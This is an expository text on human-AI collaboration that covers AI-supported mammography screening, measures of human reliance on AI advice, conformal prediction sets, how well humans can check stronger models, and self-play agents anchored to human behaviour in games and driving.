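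*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

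| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the share of cancers detected at screening rose by 6.7 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, the reduction among the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

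Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period. Of the 76, 53 were invasive. These were mainly small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and treating them early may help. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to show how much the women benefited.

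In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, examinations with a risk score of 10 made up 7% of the AI group and contained 208 of its 244 detected cancers. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained only six. A system that cleared those examinations without a radiologist would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings but missed the six cancers. Under the deferral objective, a radiologist should read them if finding one cancer is worth about 5,000 readings. MASAI did not test this option, since at least one radiologist read every examination.

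The trial also did not test whether a learned referral rule would do better. The researchers fixed the score bands in advance, and the score estimated the risk of cancer, not the chance that a radiologist would miss it. Radiologists in the AI group also saw scores and marks that those in the control group did not. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and less likely to recall healthy women in low-risk ones. The trial's design does not allow these effects to be separated from the effect of assigning second readers by risk.

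The result may also depend on which radiologists took part. All 16 worked at one centre, most had more than five years' experience, and those with two years or less could not read alone in the AI group. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI.

Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. In a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it. The review advises against combining these results with MASAI's into one figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

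## Helping people judge when to follow the model

The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the AI's risk score but made the final decision themselves. A person in that position has to judge in each case whether to follow the advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

### Measuring reliance

Questionnaires about trust are a poor measure of reliance, because people may trust a system just for agreeing with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour instead. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

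The informative cases are those in which the person and the AI initially disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if they agree from the start, the final answer does not show whether the advice had any influence. Suppose the doctor with the readmission model judges 200 patients before she sees its predictions. She and the model disagree about 50 of them, and the model is right about 30 of those 50. A colleague starts with the same judgements but uses the advice differently.

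| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name | Doctor | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 21 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 9 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 8 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 | 5 |

Researchers turn these counts into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the model's answer when the model is right and the person's first answer was wrong. It is 21/30 = 70% for the doctor and 28/30 = 93% for her colleague. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it is right and the model is wrong. It is 8/20 = 40% for the doctor and 15/20 = 75% for her colleague.

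Some studies report only the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people adopt the model's advice. The doctor and her colleague both switched in 33 of 50 cases, a switch fraction of 66%, but her final decisions on the disputed patients were 58% accurate and her colleague's were 86% accurate. Weight of advice, a measure for numerical estimates, has the same weakness. A user who raises an estimate from 20 to 25 after the model suggests 40 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25 whether or not the model was right.

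Looking at only one of the ratios can also mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, meaning people followed good advice more often. But they also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, because people followed bad advice more often.

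Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's advice may change how they behave. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people form their own prediction before the final decision, partly so that they do not anchor entirely on the recommendation. Much everyday software shows the advice at once, so over-reliance there could be worse than these experiments suggest. Most participants were also laypeople, and only two of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used people with relevant expertise.

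### Why adding a person may not help

Suppose the doctor and the model agree about the other 150 patients and are right about 130 of them. The model alone is right for 80% of all patients, and the doctor alone for 75%. After seeing the model's advice, the doctor is right for 79.5%. The advice improved her decisions, but she would have done slightly better by following it every time. Her colleague is right for 86.5%, which is better than either the model or the doctor alone.

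The two ratios explain the difference. Let u be the share of all cases in which only the person is right at first, and v the share in which only the model is right. If people keep every answer they share with the model, then

team accuracy − model accuracy = u × (relative self-reliance) − v × (1 − relative AI reliance).

The first term is the share of cases in which the person corrects the model's error, and the second is the share in which the person overrides a right answer. With u at 10% and v at 15%, the doctor corrects the model in 4% of cases and wrongly overrides it in 4.5%. Her colleague corrects it in 7.5% and wrongly overrides it in 1%.

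If the person and the model made the same errors, u and v would both be zero and neither could help the other. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, explain that a person and a model can make different errors because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, a model estimated property prices from a table of data, while participants also saw a photograph of the property. The combined estimates were better than those of either alone.

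Such differences make a gain possible, but to achieve it, the person has to recognise when the model is wrong in a disagreement, and that can be as hard as the original task.

### Average results across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that the doctor's result is typical. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

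| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
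| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. One of the experiments included two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

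Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern may arise more simply, because people often give advice too little weight, as Kong and colleagues found. This does much more harm when the AI's judgement is better than theirs. However, underweighting cannot explain the bird-classification result. People who switched at random between their own answers and the AI's would score between 73% and 81%, so those who reached 90% must have been telling good advice from bad.

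Neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly changed the results, although researchers had studied both heavily. The results also varied widely between experiments, and researchers had chosen the tasks, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. It is still a reason not to assume that combining people with a model will help.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer systems show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and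 extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

### Explanations and feedback

The 2026 analysis also found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its answers. The explanations may have led people to follow the AI more often without helping them judge its advice, which would still raise their accuracy if the AI was usually right.

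Recent experiments support this reading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants did not override wrong advice more often. The rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely when its predictions were wrong, but hardly changed their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the prediction first and then an explanation. After the explanation was added, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

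*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), an earlier review of the field, had already concluded that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants weren't told the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, a participant who follows a convincing but wrong explanation never finds out it was wrong. Players in the Marvin game, by contrast, learned where the AI failed because they saw the result of each choice.

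Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results. As before, the table compares the person and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone. Each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

| | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
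| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| All studies with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All studies without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but it was based on only 24 results and its interval included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how much to trust them.

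That conclusion is plausible but untested. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The effect could also be larger than estimated, because most studies averaged over all cases, including early ones, before participants had learned anything. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive feedback would test the conclusion directly.

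Feedback at work is often slow or ambiguous, and Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from it. The doctor waits weeks to find out whether a patient returns to hospital. If she places a patient in the outpatient programme and the patient stays well, the model's prediction may have been wrong or the programme may have worked. Practice on past cases with known outcomes would give her quicker and clearer feedback.

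Other methods make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list several that improved reliance, including second opinions and cognitive forcing, which requires users to make an effort before they can act on the advice. But their review covers few studies of each method, and the extra effort takes time.

### Offering a set of answers

A model can also show its uncertainty by offering several possible answers. Conformal prediction does this by choosing the number of answers case by case, so that the set contains the right one at a rate the developer fixes in advance. Suppose a developer wants sets of dog breeds that include the right breed at least 80% of the time:

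1. Take photographs that played no part in training and whose breeds are known. This example uses nine, though a real system would use hundreds or thousands.
2. For each photograph, subtract the probability the model gave to the right breed from 1. A high score means that the model did badly. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of photographs plus one by the target rate, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
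4. For a new photograph, include every breed whose score is 0.70 or less, which means every breed with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model assigns a new photograph a probability of 85% for beagle and 10% for basset hound, the set contains only beagle. If it assigns 45% to beagle, 35% to basset hound and 20% to foxhound, the set contains beagle and basset hound.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 80% chance of falling in the lowest eight, and in those cases the set includes the right breed. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets. Like the error guarantees for abstention, this guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases.

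Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets in a preregistered trial. They randomly assigned 450 people to nine groups of 50, one for each combination of three tasks and three levels of help. Participants either named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in online comments, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

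The table gives differences between groups in standard deviations.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the average conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in accuracy over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy over three fixed answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Speed compared with no help | 0.4 faster (not significant) | 0.2 slower (not significant) | 0.9 faster |
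| Accuracy of the model's top answer alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

Conformal sets improved accuracy significantly on all three tasks compared with both no help and fixed sets. On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed ones. When the researchers repeated that task with larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. The sets made people significantly faster only on the names task, perhaps because reading and weighing several options takes time.

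This is good evidence that conformal sets are more useful than fixed ones, although the researchers replaced one planned dataset and used a simpler statistical test than planned. No group saw the model's best answer with a stated confidence, so the trial does not show whether sets are better than this more common display. On emotions and names, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. Participants also had 20 practice cases and saw the right answer after every case, so people without such feedback might gain less.

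Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that the best way for a decision-maker to use a conformal set is undefined. A decision-maker can weigh a calibrated probability against the harm of each possible mistake, but a set does not show which of its members is more likely. Suppose an online doctor examines a photograph of a patient's skin and receives the set "psoriasis or melanoma". She might check whether the set includes her own diagnosis, treat the two conditions as equally likely, or prepare for the worse one and refer the patient to a specialist. These strategies can lead to different decisions, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one.

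The guarantee is also easy to misread. The 90% rate is an average over all patients and, as with a single abstention threshold, may not hold for unusual cases, so the doctor cannot conclude that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two conditions. Separate thresholds can protect groups of patients, but no method can guarantee the rate for each patient without further assumptions.

Cresswell and colleagues found that people can benefit from prediction sets without a rule for using them. But their participants only had to pick a label, and every mistake counted the same. The lack of a rule matters more in medicine, where missing a melanoma is far worse than making an unnecessary referral. There, a set may work best as a reminder of conditions to rule out, with a probability beside each.

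### Checking stronger models

When a model improves, people have fewer of its errors to correct and more chances to override a right answer. Suppose a new readmission model is right about 95% of patients, while the doctor and her colleague are each still right about 75% on their own. In 2% of cases the person is right and the model is wrong, and in 22% the model is right and the person is wrong. If both people rely on advice as before, the colleague corrects the model in 1.5% of cases and wrongly overrides it in almost as many, so her gain shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to almost nothing. The doctor would lower the accuracy of the final decisions by nearly 6 points. Both could adapt by following the model more often, but they would then catch fewer of its remaining errors.

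Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much human answers could add to the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. They assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception, and collected answers from more than 420 laypeople. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. On only 8.9% of items were people right and the model wrong, so even a perfect choice between the two answers would have reached only about 78%.

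The best method the researchers tried chose between the answers by comparing stated confidence, after correcting those figures using separate questions. It reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, but the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the true gain could be zero. The method rarely identified the cases in which people were right and the model wrong. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

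For questions on which the model had low confidence, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

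*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more room for improvement but no reliable way to use it. Its 3,957 items included unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at deception. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items, and groups of three unaided people on 62.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers chose tasks because models found them hard, so ordinary work probably offers less room for improvement.

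One study tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. People who had help from the AI also made errors more like its own. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, but those who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, because the people with help did better on the items Sonnet got right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors. The study did not isolate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, but the same pattern appeared with a second method and Google's Gemini.

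One objection is that these studies tested untrained people on unfamiliar tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might do much better, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, unlike the workers in Kong and colleagues' data. The gains were larger for people who were better at getting useful answers, checking them for errors and judging how far to rely on them. Human checking could remain useful for longer if training can teach these skills, but this correlation does not show that training would work. People would also have less room to improve on a model stronger than GPT-4o.

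The division of work may matter as much as the skill of the checker. In most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests giving people the parts they have better information about, such as judging whether a patient takes her medication, instead of asking them to check every prediction.

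A hospital may keep a doctor involved for reasons other than accuracy. It may need her to take legal responsibility, or it may object on ethical grounds to letting a model decide. The model then needs to improve the doctor's decisions, which it usually does. But a hospital that relies on her to catch the model's mistakes should measure how many she catches.

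## Behaving in ways people expect

People can catch or avoid a system's mistakes more easily when it fails where they expect it to. When they have to coordinate with a system, as drivers do with a self-driving car, they also need it to follow human customs. Training a system only for accuracy or reward does not guarantee that it will do either of these things.

### How people judge what a model can do

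A language model can attempt almost anything, so its users have to decide which tasks to give it. They cannot test it on every task, so they infer from a few answers how it will do elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, given its answer to another question x′.

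People's beliefs about what a model can do determine which questions they give it, so a model that knows more can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. If she realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, she gives it just those questions and gets 100 right answers. If she sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, she may trust it with all 300 questions and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She is then worse off with the stronger model if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

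To study how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, but the revisions that did occur followed a pattern. A version of BERT trained on the survey predicted them with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the model's answer had been right.

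The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of real people to estimate how well users' beliefs would match the performance of eight models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when users are confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With weights suited to a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. That gap is small and is based on predicted beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions.

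People may misjudge language models because they treat them like other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people saw how an agent did on one task and predicted how it would do on another. They predicted well for humans but poorly for language models.

### Errors on easy tasks

We usually expect someone who can solve hard problems to solve easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examines whether this holds for language models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But no range of questions was easy enough that the models never erred or that people could reliably spot their errors, even when the models were large and had been further trained to follow instructions. The researchers later collected dozens of similar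 failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were anecdotes, so they do not show how often the models failed.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also found later models making errors on tasks that people find easy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models that reason at length before answering still failed at simple counting and logic tasks. They sometimes failed at well-known puzzles even when these had been simplified until they were trivial. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people and models only partly agreed about which words were hard to find in spelling puzzles. Models missed some words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time.

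Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that contained a hidden obstacle. In their opening example, a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the obstacle and declined to go ahead on 54.8% of requests. Eight of the 12 did so on fewer than 30%. The models often had the necessary knowledge. GLM-5.1, for example, recognised the obstacle but complied anyway on 44.0% of requests. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail, so these figures do not estimate error rates in everyday use.

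The gap between people and models was wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong record in reasoning and coding. The models tended to succeed on different questions, so a user could learn little about one from experience with another. This study and the car-wash study date from July 2026, and models released since then may do better.

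Even failures on very similar questions can be hard to predict. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight models 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, though it did not measure how well people do on them. All eight models failed the same three questions on every attempt and solved the same ten others every time. Some of the failed questions were in the same category as solved ones, so a user who saw a model solve one question could easily be wrong about whether it would solve the next.

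### When unexpected errors matter

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks deter people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks do. In a preregistered experiment, 577 people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

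The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users care about whether a tool matches their expectations and also about how clearly they can see what it can do. For example, people rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it does.

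The errors in this experiment were easy to learn because they all fell at one end of the range and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Players in the Marvin game also learned to work around errors confined to one kind of object. Unexpected errors probably do more harm when users cannot find the pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point in economic terms.

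### Why practice with copies fails with people

In self-play, an agent learns by trial and error, playing with copies of itself. This method has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In those games, one side's loss is the other's gain, so an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only benefit from a weaker one's mistakes.

When players share a reward, one player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent chooses a path that leads to a shared reward of 8 if its partner makes the best move. The partner makes a different move, and they get 1.

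Copies of an agent that learn together can also settle on conventions that people do not share. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No human partner would understand this at once. Similarly, cars rewarded for avoiding collisions have no reason to prefer one side of the road, as long as they all choose the same side.

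Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a small population of agents, and some with a model that imitated people. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchen layouts and split the recordings into two sets. They used one set to build the model for training and the other to build a second imitation model, which served as a simulated person. They then paired the agents with the simulated person and with 60 real people.

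| Partner | Agents trained with other agents | Agent trained with the imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | Excellent scores | Not the point of comparison |
| Simulated person | Much lower scores, often no better than plain imitation | Clearly higher scores |
| Real people | Lower scores in three kitchens | Higher scores in three kitchens, about equal to the best rival in two |

With real people, the overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed games in which participants had not cooperated; with those games included, the p-value was 0.06.

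The advantage may have been smaller with real people because they adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Real people could learn to stay clear, but the simulated person could not. The agent trained with the imitation model was more flexible and often adapted to the route a person chose.

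Another approach is to train an agent with partners that follow many different conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen in the user study for *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi, an agent trained this way, was the only one to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner. But a varied set of partners may still not cover what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners varied but all played to maximise the score. When its partner tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced worthless orders.

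### A penalty for straying from human behaviour

The main remedy combines self-play with human data. A developer first trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, to imitate recorded human behaviour. This anchor policy, τ (tau), then stays fixed. The agent's own policy, π (pi), learns through self-play to maximise

expected reward − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy strays from the anchor:

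D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The sum runs over all possible actions a. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows when the agent often takes actions that people rarely take. The weight λ controls how much the divergence matters. When λ is zero, the agent learns by self-play alone, and when λ is very high, it just copies people.

For a single decision with known rewards r(a), the best policy π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp[r(a)/λ]. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, where people steer right 99% of the time. After practicing with copies of itself, the agent expects a reward of 1.1 for steering left and 1.0 for steering right. It steers left in about 3% of cases when λ is 0.1, and in more than 99% when λ is 0.01.

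The formula also shows how often the agent repeats human mistakes. Suppose people make a certain mistake 20% of the time and λ is 0.1. If the mistake lowers the reward by 0.1, the agent still makes it about 8% of the time. If it lowers the reward by 1, the agent almost never makes it. With the penalty, the agent therefore keeps human habits that do little harm and drops serious errors, provided that the reward reflects how harmful they are.

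### Diplomacy with real people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support. In the version studied, players cannot talk and must communicate through their moves. The two agents, both called Diplodocus, modeled other players as following human habits to varying degrees, but applied only a small penalty to their own departures from those habits.

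The researchers ran 200 games with a total of 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who did not know which player was the AI. The table compares the results with those from separate games against other programs. A player's score is a share of the game's total, so the average is one seventh, or about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Score with people | Score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
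| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some lower penalty weights | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 13% |

DORA scored slightly below average with people, although the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game. In the games with people, the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the Diplodocus agents' lead over BRBot could be due to chance. Their lead was much clearer in the games with programs.

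Starting from human behaviour was not enough without the continuing penalty. An agent that began by imitating people and then learned by ordinary self-play scored only 15% in games with programs, and its moves became less human-like during training. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

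### Driving with recorded traffic

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the method to simulated driving, using 30 minutes of human data. They reversed the order of the two policies in the KL term so that it penalises an agent for neglecting actions that people take. The table shows results from 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training.

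| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Reached goal among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The self-play agent's collision rate tripled when it moved from copies to recorded drivers. The anchor roughly halved its collisions among recorded drivers.

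In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their agents far more practice through self-play, equivalent to about 60 years of driving. When the agents drove among recorded drivers, adding 30 minutes of human data to their training cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of human data had a rate of 1.6%. Adding human data also made collisions less severe, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone.

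However, the agent with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often (in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%), so the share of scenes it completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed (96.8%, compared with 96.7%). In the 200 hardest scenes, anchored agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

### The cost of imitating people

Training on human data may limit an agent to human performance or teach it human mistakes. This is a real problem for pure imitation. The chess engine Maia learned from tens of millions of online games to predict the moves of players at a chosen level, and it plays without looking ahead. In the piece-naming format, Maia playing alone scored 40% against a team of Leela and Maia. Hamade and colleagues then gave Maia a search of possible future moves, and the resulting engine scored about 60% in that format when it named the pieces for another copy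 of Maia.

Reinforcement learning can likewise make an agent perform better than the people it learned from. In some Overcooked kitchens, the agent that had practised with an imitation model scored significantly higher with people than people did with one another. In the 2024 driving study, replaying the recorded human actions took cars off the road in more than 12% of cases, partly because the data were noisy. The anchored agents left the road in 2% to 4% of cases.

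Anchoring agents to human driving slightly reduced their measured performance. With λ at 0.06, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents deviated 60% less from the paths of human drivers than agents trained by self-play alone, but the share that reached their goals fell by about one percentage point. Agents trained with a larger λ left the road more often, so they did copy some mistakes. In the 2026 study, anchored agents also took longer, averaging 64 time steps per scene compared with 38. That would be a drawback if speed were the goal, but they used some of the extra time to yield at junctions and keep a greater distance from other cars.

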